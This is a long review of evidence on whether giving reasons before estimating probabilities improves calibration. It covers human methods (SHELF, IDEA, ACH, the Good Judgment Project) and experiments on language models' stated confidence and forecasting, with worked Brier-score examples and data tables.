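Governments and companies often need probabilities where data are scarce, such as for the spread of a new pest or the side effects of a new drug. Formal procedures for getting these estimates from specialists are called expert elicitation. In two widely used procedures, SHELF and IDEA, experts each give an estimate, discuss the reasons for their estimates as a group, and then produce a second estimate.

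SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, usually brings a small group of experts together in a workshop. They review the evidence, and each privately writes down a judgement. A facilitator then shows the group everyone's answers and asks members to explain where they differ. In *SHELF*, Gosling (2018) describes the group sharing information until it reaches a consensus. Members reach consensus when they agree on what a "rational impartial observer" would conclude after listening to them, even if their own beliefs still differ. HSTalks covers this concept in its online course on the method.

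IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Hemming's *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation* describes a version in which experts research the problem independently and give a private, anonymous estimate. They then see how their estimates compare, discuss the differences with a facilitator, and give a second anonymous estimate. The organizers average the second estimates instead of requiring a consensus, which gives a forceful speaker less control over the result. Experts also give the lowest and highest plausible values before their best guess, which makes them think about evidence in both directions.

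In both methods, experts give their first number after looking at the evidence but before having to defend a position to anyone. Writing the number down privately keeps the first person to speak from anchoring the whole group, but experts may then be reluctant to change their own first numbers.

In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming and four co-authors tested IDEA on 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, such as changes in its physical environment and wildlife. They randomly divided 76 people with varying knowledge of the reef into eight groups, collected both rounds of estimates remotely, and scored the estimates once the outcomes were known. The groups' averages were almost always more accurate than individual members' estimates, and both individuals and groups did better in the second round than in the first.

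*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* likewise credits the protocol with improving accuracy. But some of the improvement in individual scores between rounds can happen without anyone giving a reason. If $n$ experts give probabilities $f_1$ to $f_n$ for an event with outcome $d$, their average Brier score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i-d)^2=(\bar f-d)^2+\text{Var}(f),$$

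where $\bar f$ is the group's average probability. Anything that brings the experts closer together reduces the second term. Suppose four experts say 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, then see one another's numbers and each move halfway to the average of 0.6. The variance falls from 0.05 to 0.0125, so their average score improves by 0.0375 whether or not the event happens.

A fairer test is whether the group's average becomes more accurate between rounds, because estimates that simply move closer together leave the average unchanged. Even an improvement may have little to do with weighing reasons. One expert may know a fact that the others lacked, or the discussion may reveal that people had understood the question differently, which Hemming and co-authors say happened in the reef study. To isolate the effect of reasons, researchers would have to let members of some groups see only one another's numbers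 and members of other groups see the reasons as well.

### The Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

The Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) requires individual intelligence analysts to weigh evidence before they reach a conclusion. Richards Heuer of the CIA devised it to stop analysts from favouring evidence for the explanation they already prefer. After the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, a 2004 US law required intelligence agencies to use structured techniques of this kind. An American government handbook describes ACH as highly effective but cites no evidence.

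The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. Going row by row, they rate how consistent the evidence is with each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). They then remove evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well and add up only the negative ratings. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks as the most likely.

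Ignoring the positive ratings can produce bad answers. Suppose four pieces of evidence strongly support hypothesis A and a fifth strongly contradicts it, while hypothesis B has four neutral ratings and one mild contradiction. A scores −2 and B scores −1, so B ranks higher. But if the pieces are independent, each of the first four is three times as likely under A as under B, and the fifth is three times as likely under B, the evidence favours A by 3⁴/3, or 27 to 1.

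*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes an experiment with 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months in the job. The researchers randomly assigned half to learn the method (ACH) in a half-day session and then use it. The other half learned it only after the experiment.

The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language or having a job, were in each tribe. They also knew which of these characteristics the man had. If the characteristics are independent of one another within each tribe, probability theory gives a 46% chance that he was from the Conda, 31% for the Dengo, 15% for the Bango and 8% for the Acanda.

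Analysts in the comparison group also had to give reasons. They had to consider how likely each hypothesis was, name the most informative evidence and explain why the rejected hypotheses were wrong. The experiment therefore compared two ways of giving reasons, and had no group that gave probabilities without giving reasons first. After the written analysis, all the analysts gave a probability for each tribe and rated how useful each characteristic was.

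| Measure | ACH | No set technique |
|---|---|---|
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 12% | 52% |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Average total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Average error per probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the evidence | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Neither group did well. Random numbers between 0 and 100% would have been off by 33 points on average, and someone picking a tribe at random would have been right 25% of the time. The ACH group's larger error could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2 points in favour of ACH to 11 points against it. So the experiment makes a large benefit from ACH on this task unlikely, but it does not establish that ACH does harm.

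On the 12 characteristics alone, the Acanda and the Conda are about equally likely, at roughly a third each. The Conda are much more likely overall only because their base rate is six times as high. ACH has no step for base rates, and analysts who concentrated on filling in the table mostly left them out.

The rule about negative ratings probably did less harm, because most analysts ignored it. Only 5 of the 25 analysts in the ACH group relied solely on inconsistent evidence, while 19 added up evidence on both sides. Nine analysts in the group reached final conclusions that did not match their own revised tables. In the comparison group, the conclusion followed from the preceding analysis in all 16 cases that the researchers could check.

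The ACH group was much better at recognizing which evidence was informative, but its probabilities were no more accurate. Analysts who judged the evidence better also tended to give better probabilities in the comparison group, but that link almost disappeared in the ACH group. The researchers had not predicted this result, and it comes from only 25 people per group. The method may have led analysts to focus on each row of the table at the expense of combining the evidence for each tribe.

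Adjusting each analyst's four probabilities afterwards so that they added up to 100% cut the average error across both groups from 23 to 15 points and nearly eliminated the difference in accuracy between the groups. Averaging the adjusted probabilities of all 50 analysts reduced the error further, to 9 points. But averaging random numbers reduced their error by a similar amount, so this further reduction is weak evidence of the analysts' collective knowledge. However, averaging also made the analysts' ranking of the tribes more accurate, which it could not do for random numbers.

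### Later tests of the technique

The evidence in the tribe problem was precise and reliable, unlike the evidence in real intelligence work. Later studies used more people and more realistic material.

In *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020), people playing the part of analysts gave probabilities before and after using ACH, so the study comes close to testing number-first judgement with a chance to revise. Their probabilities became less coherent, meaning that they broke the rules of probability more, and were not significantly more accurate than a control group's. When the researchers averaged people's answers, the averages from before ACH were more accurate than those from after it, and the gap grew with the size of the group. This would be expected if ACH gave everyone some of the same errors, since averaging cannot remove shared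 errors. People using ACH also tended to treat two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as independent.

Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 Canadian graduates six criminal cases to assess. The evidence used vague words such as "likely" and came from informants of varying reliability. People who used ACH gave probabilities that were no more coherent than those of people who did not, and both groups gave inconsistent answers to cases that differed only in surface details. Those who used ACH also tended to treat evidence that favoured neither hypothesis as support for the one it mentioned. For example, a report of a 50% chance that a suspect belongs to a gang should count equally for both possibilities, but people rated it as more consistent with membership. The cases had no correct answers, so the study could not measure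 accuracy.

Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, tested whether the technique reduces a different bias, the tendency of expert witnesses to side with whoever hired them. They asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to assess a child's allegation of sexual abuse for the defence, the prosecution side or the court. Half used ACH and half used the standard German procedure, which already requires experts to test alternative explanations. People working for the defence gave more weight to evidence against the child's statement than those working for the prosecution side did, and ACH did not significantly reduce this bias. ACH also had no significant effect on how credible they found the statement, but those ratings did not differ by employer, so there was no bias to correct. The sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized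 effect, but the study could easily have missed a small one.

Training can make analysts search for evidence more evenly. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) gave a 40-minute training session to more than half of one European country's national risk analysts and to a group of master's students. Both groups scored lower afterwards on a test of confirmation bias, which here meant choosing evidence that could only confirm a hypothesis. Everyone received the training, so some of the change could come from taking a similar test twice. The study also did not measure the accuracy of probabilities, and the tribe experiment suggests that people can get better at handling evidence without giving better probabilities.

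### The Good Judgment Project

The largest study of trained forecasters comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, started in 2011. Five research teams competed to predict world events. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, did so much better than the rest that IARPA stopped funding the other four after two years.

*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 volunteers on 344 questions over three years. A typical question was whether the UN General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by a given date. On average, forecasters gave the outcome they thought most likely a 65.4% probability, and it happened 63.3% of the time, so they were overconfident by 2.1 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives the figure as 3%. Both figures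 are much smaller than the 9 points an earlier review found across other studies.

The project randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and randomly chose which of them received an hour of training before they began.

| Group | Mean confidence | Share right | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
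| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Training significantly reduced overconfidence among people who worked alone, and about two-thirds of the reduction came from lower confidence. Untrained teams were not significantly less overconfident than untrained individuals. The team members were right more often but also slightly more confident.

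The training had four main parts. It told forecasters to start from base rates, to average several opinions (including their own at different times), and to use statistical models where they could. It also explained common biases and warned against being overconfident or too cautious. Forecasters then took a test, stated their confidence in each answer, and saw how they had done.

Listing reasons for and against was not one of these parts. Any benefit from it would have been mixed with the effects of base rates, averaging, the warning and the feedback. Moore and colleagues say that they cannot tell which parts helped. The warning alone could explain some of the drop in confidence, but telling people about overconfidence had done little in the laboratory, so the practice test or the advice on base rates may have mattered more.

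Writing reasons was a larger part of working in a team. The project encouraged team members to explain their forecasts, look for good evidence and challenge one another. But members could also see their teammates' forecasts and share news that others had missed, and either could have improved accuracy even if no one weighed reasons more carefully.

Even people who worked alone without training were only about 4 points overconfident, so something that everyone shared may have helped. All forecasters received regular Brier scores and saw their names on a leaderboard. They also had to give every possible outcome a probability, with the total adding up to 100%, which is a mild way of making people consider the alternative. None of these features varied between groups, so we cannot tell from the tournament how much each one contributed. Calibration did not improve as forecasters gained experience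 over the three years, which is some evidence against feedback having gradually taught them to be well calibrated.

Some forecasts were bad despite the small overall figure. In 7.8% of cases, forecasters claimed to be certain, but they were right only 84% of the time, compared with 90% when they gave a probability of 95%. Claims of certainty were least reliable soon after a question opened, when forecasters had the least information.

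*Developing expert political judgment* (2016) covers four years of tournaments and reports that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% compared with a control group. Lower average confidence can explain only a little of that improvement. Using the formula from the first section, an overall gap of 4.3 points adds 0.043², or about 0.002, to a Brier score. For a forecaster who scores 0.20, an improvement of 6 to 11% is 0.012 to 0.022. Most of the improvement must therefore have other causes, such as more accurate starting points or a better sense of which events were likely. Base rates could plausibly provide both.

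### What good forecasters write

Forecasters in these tournaments often wrote rationales, which researchers have compared with the forecasters' accuracy. In 2020, Shi Zong, Alan Ritter and Eduard Hovy studied comments from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, and reports by financial analysts who predicted company earnings. The researchers measured features such as emotional language, expressions of uncertainty and readability. A computer model could predict who was a skilled forecaster from the language alone.

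Christopher Karvetski and five co-authors, including Tetlock, examined forecasters' reasoning more directly in 2022. They used software to find rationales that referred to comparable past cases, and to measure how far each rationale acknowledged and tried to reconcile conflicting considerations. The best forecasters did more of both. Many of them were "superforecasters", the project's name for the people with the best records. Training and teamwork, which had improved accuracy, also made other people's rationales more like those of superforecasters.

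These findings fit the advice to list both sides, but the people who follow it differ from other forecasters in many ways. Moore and colleagues report that most volunteers spent several hours a week on their forecasts and some spent more than ten. Someone who reads for ten hours will probably both find more objections and make better forecasts. *Developing expert political judgment* also found that cognitive ability and practice each contributed to accuracy.

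An example shows how large a misleading difference this can produce. Suppose 30% of forecasters are diligent, with an average Brier score of 0.15, and mention both sides in 60% of their rationales. The other 70% score 0.25 and mention both sides in 20%. Writing about both sides has no effect on anyone's score. If everyone writes equally often, 18% of all rationales are two-sided ones by diligent forecasters and 14% are two-sided ones by the rest. The average score for two-sided rationales is then

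$$\frac{0.18\times0.15+0.14\times0.25}{0.32}\approx0.194,$$

compared with 0.232 for all the others. A researcher who did not know who was diligent would see a clear advantage for two-sided reasoning that did not exist.

Training's effect on rationales is stronger evidence because the project assigned training at random. The training changed both what people wrote and how accurate they were. But the course taught people to look for comparable past cases, so they could have become more accurate by starting from a better initial estimate, and mentioned the cases only because they had used them. If so, asking untrained forecasters to write in the same style might not improve their accuracy.

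The probability a forecaster chooses can also affect the rationale. Someone who has already settled on 97% has less to say for the other side than someone who has settled on 50%. A forecast of 50% always gets a Brier score of 0.25, while well-calibrated forecasts of 97% average about 0.03, and lower scores are better. Comparing individual rationales without adjusting for question difficulty could therefore make two-sided reasoning look harmful, even if skilled forecasters do more of it. To test whether it helps, researchers would have to randomly assign some forecasters to write about both sides, and give everyone the same questions, information and time.

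## Language models answering questions with and without reasoning first

Researchers can test the effect of giving reasons first more cleanly on a language model than on people, because they can ask the same model the same question with and without reasoning, and the first attempt does not affect the second. Few studies do exactly this. Some compare two different models, some vary the length of the reasoning, and some measure something other than the confidence a model states.

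### Early prompts for stated confidence

The first studies used models that did not reason at length unless a prompt told them to. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that adding a chain of thought did not make stated confidence better calibrated, but asking for several guesses with a probability for each did. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested both prompts and others on five models, including GPT-4. With a plain prompt, the models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of five. Some prompts cut the ECE a lot, but none was consistently best, and the models' confidence remained a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

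One of these prompts could lower confidence without improving the model's judgement. The model broke a problem into steps and gave its confidence in each, and the researchers multiplied the numbers together. Five steps at 0.95 each come to 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. An overconfident model may look better calibrated only because the multiplication lowers its overall confidence on every problem.

### Reasoning models and ordinary models

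*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that reasoning helps. It compares six reasoning models with non-reasoning versions of the same underlying models, using 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. Two, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, contain short factual questions, which chain of thought does little to help models answer. The other four are the mathematics and non-mathematics parts of two hard multiple-choice collections, SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro.

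All the models got the same instructions to work through the question, assess their confidence, and choose one of ten labelled ranges, from "almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) to "almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). The ordinary models therefore wrote a chain of thought too. Reasoning models differ by trying out other answers, checking their work and backtracking, which Yoon and colleagues call slow thinking.

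The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset. The table compares one pair, Qwen2.5-Instruct and the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen, which is built on Qwen2.5. In each cell, the figure for Qwen2.5-Instruct comes first.

| Questions | Share right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 71.8% → 72.7% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.176 → 0.157 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
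| NonambigQA | 51.7% → 49.1% | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.303 → 0.241 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
| SuperGPQA, maths | 48.5% → 59.2% | 0.230 → 0.115 | 0.295 → 0.218 | 0.621 → 0.677 |
| SuperGPQA, other | 33.3% → 40.1% | 0.431 → 0.245 | 0.416 → 0.305 | 0.522 → 0.537 |
| MMLU-Pro, maths | 66.9% → 78.5% | 0.094 → 0.105 | 0.170 → 0.121 | 0.806 → 0.842 |
| MMLU-Pro, other | 56.0% → 64.6% | 0.230 → 0.039 | 0.283 → 0.213 | 0.636 → 0.654 |

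On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 and R1-Distill-Qwen answered almost the same share of questions correctly, so nearly all the improvement in calibration came from differences in their confidence. Qwen2.5 put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence ranges, while R1-Distill-Qwen spread its answers more widely. Another reasoning model, GLM-Z1, was 7 percentage points less accurate on NonambigQA than its non-reasoning counterpart but was still better calibrated.

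On the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, the Brier score improved because the model solved more problems. The first term in Murphy's formula for the score depends only on the share of right answers, and it fell from 0.221 to 0.169. That drop of 0.052 is slightly larger than the whole drop in the Brier score (0.049). On TriviaQA, the same term accounted for only 0.004 of the 0.019 improvement.

A model's calibration can improve and still be poor. On the non-mathematics questions in SuperGPQA, R1-Distill-Qwen had a Brier score of 0.305, where lower is better. It would have scored 0.240 by stating a probability of 0.401 every time, which was the share of questions it answered correctly.

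The count of 33 is a little too high. It seems to leave out ECE on the multiple-choice questions, since R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE was slightly worse on MMLU-Pro mathematics. The main tables also list identical figures for QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode on all six datasets. This is presumably a copying error, and it puts six of the 36 results in doubt.

Qwen3 provides the cleanest comparison because its long reasoning can be switched on and off. Yoon and colleagues report separate figures for it from a test in which models stated their confidence only in words. Switching the reasoning on cut its ECE on TriviaQA from 0.169 to 0.079, while the share of right answers rose from 71.7% to 74.2%.

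### Which parts of the reasoning help

Yoon and colleagues also made the models give an answer and a confidence level before they began reasoning and at ten points during it. This differs from the confidence before thinking that Finlay and colleagues describe, where the model goes on to solve the problem afterwards. The reasoning models' confidence became steadily more accurate as their reasoning progressed. The ordinary models showed no consistent trend, and their Brier scores on NonambigQA were best with no chain of thought.

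To find out which parts of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning mattered, the researchers removed different kinds of material from it, using GPT-4.1 for the harder edits. They then gave the model the edited reasoning and asked again for an answer and a confidence level.

| Reasoning given to the model | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
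| Without the assessment of its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Removing the alternatives and the backtracking worsened calibration the most. With only the text supporting the final answer left, the model's ECE was about as bad as with no reasoning. This resembles Koriat and colleagues' finding that writing a supporting reason barely changes people's calibration. AUROC was still higher with the supporting text than with no reasoning, though. Explicitly reasoning about confidence, which many prompts ask for, added little.

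Without hedging phrases, the model became more overconfident but better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, it almost always chose the range around 95% or the one around 65%, and its answers at 95% were generally right. The hedges seem to have lowered its probabilities to about the right level without helping it tell which answers were wrong.

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports a similar result about accuracy. A small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, attempted each of 250 mathematics problems eight times. On the same problem, attempts in which the model corrected itself were right 27 percentage points more often than those in which it did not. Attempts in which it acknowledged uncertainty were right only 1 percentage point more often than those in which it did not.

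In the editing experiment, removing the alternatives also made the text shorter, so length could explain part of the result. It is probably not the main explanation, because Yoon and colleagues also made models reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" at the end, and this did not reliably improve calibration.

They then showed ordinary models three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning and had them reason in the same way. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 got 70.9% of the questions right with or without the examples, but its ECE fell from 0.135 to 0.091 and its AUROC rose from 0.714 to 0.784. This is good evidence that a way of reasoning can improve confidence estimates by itself, because the model and its accuracy stayed the same. GLM-4's ECE fell much further, from 0.150 to 0.029, but the improvement is smaller when compared with the prompt from the main experiment, which gave an ECE of 0.084.

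### Asking for a plain number

Most people who want a probability from a model ask for a number rather than offering ten labelled ranges. When Yoon and colleagues also tested this, much of the reasoning models' advantage in calibration disappeared. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE was 0.184, compared with 0.195 for Qwen2.5. On NonambigQA, three of the four reasoning models tested had a higher ECE than their non-reasoning counterparts. Two of these differences were tiny, but GLM-Z1's ECE was 0.306, compared with 0.217 for GLM-4.

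The reasoning model had the higher AUROC in all four pairs on both datasets, often by a wide margin. On TriviaQA, for example, R1-Distill-Qwen scored 0.806 and Qwen2.5 scored 0.735. Reasoning therefore helped models rank their answers by how likely they were to be correct, whichever format they used to express confidence, but it reduced overconfidence only in some formats. A user with enough past answers to check could correct the overconfidence afterwards, while poor ranking is much harder to fix.

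Yoon and colleagues also tried the prompt that asks for several guesses on the four ordinary models. Of these prompts, it is the closest to "consider the alternative", although the model only has to name other answers, not argue for them. On TriviaQA it increased ECE for all four models, but it also increased AUROC for three. Earlier studies reported that this prompt reduced overconfidence, but it evidently does not do so for every model.

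### Ordinary step-by-step reasoning

In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) gave seven ordinary models more than 15,000 questions in 57 subjects from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. Each model gave only the letter of its answer in one condition and first reasoned in at least three steps in the other. The researchers used the token probability of the chosen letter as the measure of confidence, rather than asking the models how confident they were.

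Reasoning improved accuracy but made every model more confident, and confidence rose more for wrong answers than for right ones. The probabilities for right answers started higher, so they had less room to rise. The table gives each model's ECE for direct answers, then for answers after reasoning.

| Model | All questions | Questions with the same answer both times |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 → 0.28 | 0.06 → 0.21 |
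| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.11 → 0.29 | 0.06 → 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 → 0.38 | 0.22 → 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23 → 0.24 | 0.17 → 0.19 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.22 → 0.30 | 0.14 → 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 → 0.18 | 0.12 → 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 → 0.11 | 0.07 → 0.09 |

The last column is more revealing because it covers only the questions a model answered the same way both times. Accuracy on those questions cannot have changed, so any change in ECE must come from the model's confidence. ECE got worse for all seven models. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were better calibrated over all the questions only because reasoning led them to more right answers.

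The probability a model assigns to an answer letter means something different after a chain of thought, because by then the text has usually pointed to one option. The probability mainly reflects how clearly the text did so, and it can be high even when the argument is wrong.

A model's answer also may not follow from its reasoning. Fu and colleagues describe a question about which of four conditions is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. The model wrote that all four were symptoms but still chose the right answer. Its probability was about 10 points higher than when it answered without reasoning.

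*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) also gives reason to distrust token probabilities after reasoning. In ordinary models, a measure based on token probabilities consistently separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. In reasoning models, stated confidence did better in four of seven tests. This only weakly supports relying on stated confidence, because it tracked a model's willingness to answer rather than abstain more closely than whether the answer was right.

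Fu and colleagues' results are largely compatible with Yoon and colleagues', although they look opposite. Fu and colleagues had ordinary models write a few steps towards an answer. When Yoon and colleagues tracked ordinary models through their chain of thought, they also found no steady improvement in the models' confidence estimates, which sometimes got worse. The improvement appeared in models that considered other answers along the way.

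Fu and colleagues also found that the effect on accuracy depended on the subject. In subjects that need little reasoning, such as history and moral disputes, reasoning hardly changed accuracy and in many cases lowered it, while confidence in wrong answers rose considerably. They compare this with research on medical exams in which people did better by answering quickly from experience than by analysing the question. They acknowledge that this is only an analogy, but it fits the jam and basketball results, in which people also seemed to do worse when they had to put their reasons into words.

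### Reasoning for longer

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, conclude that extra reasoning harms calibration. They varied how many tokens Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash could use for thinking, from none to 24,576. For each of 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the model had to guess whether the reports' scientists had given it low, medium, high or very high confidence.

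The model guessed 41.7% of the labels correctly with no thinking, 45.0% with its best small thinking budget, 35.7% with 768 tokens and 41.7% with the maximum. With only 300 statements, each figure has a margin of error of more than 5 points, so the early gain could easily be luck. The increase in the model's labels is clearer, from an average of 6% too high with no thinking to 21.3% too high with 384 tokens. The same thing happened when the model judged the strength of the evidence that various substances cause cancer.

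The model overestimated how sure other people were. This is a real error, but it is not overconfidence in the sense used for people, because the model never stated how likely its own answer was to be right. A model could make this error and still correctly rate its own guesses as unreliable.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how confident two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, said they were in their own answers at low, medium and high levels of reasoning. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high reasoning raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE rose by much more.

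These two results may have the same cause. When a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE is simply its mean confidence minus its accuracy, so

$$\Delta\text{ECE}=\Delta\text{confidence}-\Delta\text{accuracy}.$$

If Mei and colleagues' figures for GPQA are percentage points, the models' confidence on it must have risen by about 5 points (10.8 − 5.5). Longer reasoning seems to make models more confident on both science and factual questions. On science questions, accuracy rises faster than confidence, so calibration improves. On factual questions, confidence rises with little to justify it, because reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned.

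Mei and colleagues also looked at questions that the models got wrong at all three levels of reasoning. ECE on these questions equals the average confidence, since none of the answers are right. It rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. This looks like entrenchment, but these questions don't show how confidence in right answers changed. If that rose by more, the models could have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

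Extra reasoning made little difference in a test of newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, 2026) asked the models for 400 statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The models gave a best estimate and a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The ranges contained it only 9 to 44% of the time, depending on the model and how much it reasoned. More reasoning produced wider ranges, but across all the models they did not contain the true value significantly more often.

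Accuracy improved with more reasoning for some models. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 71% of the true value with low reasoning to 39% with medium, then barely changed with high. For other models, the comparison is unreliable because they answered different questions at different reasoning levels. At the low setting, DeepSeek's reasoning model ran out of tokens on most questions and gave no valid answer to 89% of them. The questions it did answer tended to be easier.

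Some of the questions were also vague, such as what percentage of Germans are "extremely high in Conscientiousness", with no cutoff given for "extremely high". A narrow range is overconfident even on such a question, since a careful judge would allow for the ambiguity, but missing the true value does not necessarily show ignorance of the facts.

### Telling the model to look for flaws

More reasoning might help if it were aimed at finding flaws in the answer. Xiong and colleagues had already asked a model about its answer in a separate session, on the theory that people find other people's mistakes more easily than their own. Mei and colleagues gave a fresh copy of each model the reasoning behind its first answer and asked for a new confidence estimate, without letting it change the answer. One version of the prompt was neutral, while two others told the model to find flaws in the reasoning.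 One of those two also hid the original confidence estimate.

The neutral prompt made average ECE slightly worse. Asking for flaws generally improved it, most of all on SimpleQA. The difference is similar to that between letting people list any reasons they like and asking them for contradicting ones. But the average combined opposite results. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini became better calibrated, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, and the share of its answers with 0.90 to 0.95 confidence nearly doubled.

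As with people, asking models for flaws may simply lead them to lower every probability. Mei and colleagues did not report AUROC, which would have shown whether the critiques helped the models distinguish wrong answers from right ones. The most critical prompt made ECE slightly worse on StrategyQA, where the models were right more often, and a general drop in confidence would have that effect.

Simpler instructions to analyse the question step by step, state a confidence for each step or give five guesses produced about the same accuracy and calibration in these models as a plain request, probably because the models reason before replying anyway.

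The effect of reasoning also varies between models when the right response is not to answer. *TRAPSBench* (2026) includes questions about videos that don't contain enough information to answer them. With thinking switched on, Gemini 2.5 Flash recognized 4 to 13 percentage points more of these questions as unanswerable. Under the standard prompt, the thinking version of Qwen3-VL recognized fewer than the non-thinking version.

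## Forecasting experiments that tell language models to weigh reasons

The models in those tests answered questions that already had answers. Each correct step in a chain of thought brings a model closer to solving a maths problem. But a reason why a government might fall next month helps only if the model gives it the right weight, and the model can't settle the question by reasoning. Reasoning could therefore help less with forecasts than with maths problems, or make forecasts worse.

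### Reasons for no, then reasons for yes

Danny Halawi and three co-authors wrote a prompt for *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) that has a model weigh reasons for and against an outcome, and later studies reused it. The model first restates the question in more detail. It then gives a few reasons why the answer might be no and a few why it might be yes, and rates the strength of each. After weighing the reasons, it writes an initial probability, considers whether it is overconfident or underconfident, and writes a final one. Volunteers in a 1980 study by Koriat and colleagues followed much the same steps, including rating the strength of their reasons, but gave only one probability.

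*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that Halawi's team developed the prompt's wording by tracking how edits changed the Brier score and adding instructions to fix mistakes that models often made. The prompt is therefore tailored to the weaknesses of models from around the start of 2024, and newer models may have different ones.

### Reasons against a bare number

Karger and colleagues used this prompt, slightly modified, in the first round of ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions that the Forecasting Research Institute keeps updating. All the questions are about future events, so no model can have seen the answers in training. Some come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Software uses public data to generate the rest, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%.

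In July 2024, the models answered 1,000 questions, half about single events and half about pairs of events. For each pair, the model had to estimate how likely it was that both events would happen, that only one would, and that neither would. Superforecasters and members of the public answered 200 of the single-event questions.

The researchers limited direct forecasts to 50 tokens, enough for a number but not an argument, and allowed up to 1,300 tokens for replies to the for-and-against prompt. These models did no hidden reasoning, so this comes close to comparing reasoning with no reasoning. The table gives the Brier score for direct forecasts, then for forecasts made after giving reasons.

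| Model | 200 single-event questions | All 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.150 → 0.136 | 0.163 → 0.144 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.149 → 0.154 | 0.160 → 0.143 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.165 → 0.155 | 0.161 → 0.171 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.165 or worse → 0.147 | 0.157 → 0.145 |

On the full set, three of these four models improved by 0.012 to 0.019. GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Qwen 1.5 also improved. They scored between 0.150 and 0.158 with reasons, while their direct forecasts scored too poorly to make a top-50 list whose last entry scored 0.171. Claude 3 Opus got worse.

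The results for individual models are less consistent. Writing reasons helped GPT-4 Turbo on the full set but not on the 200 single-event questions, while it helped Claude 3 Opus only on the single-event questions. Each score on the smaller set has a margin of error of about 0.02. Comparing two prompts on the same questions reduces that margin, but the differences on this set could still easily be due to chance.

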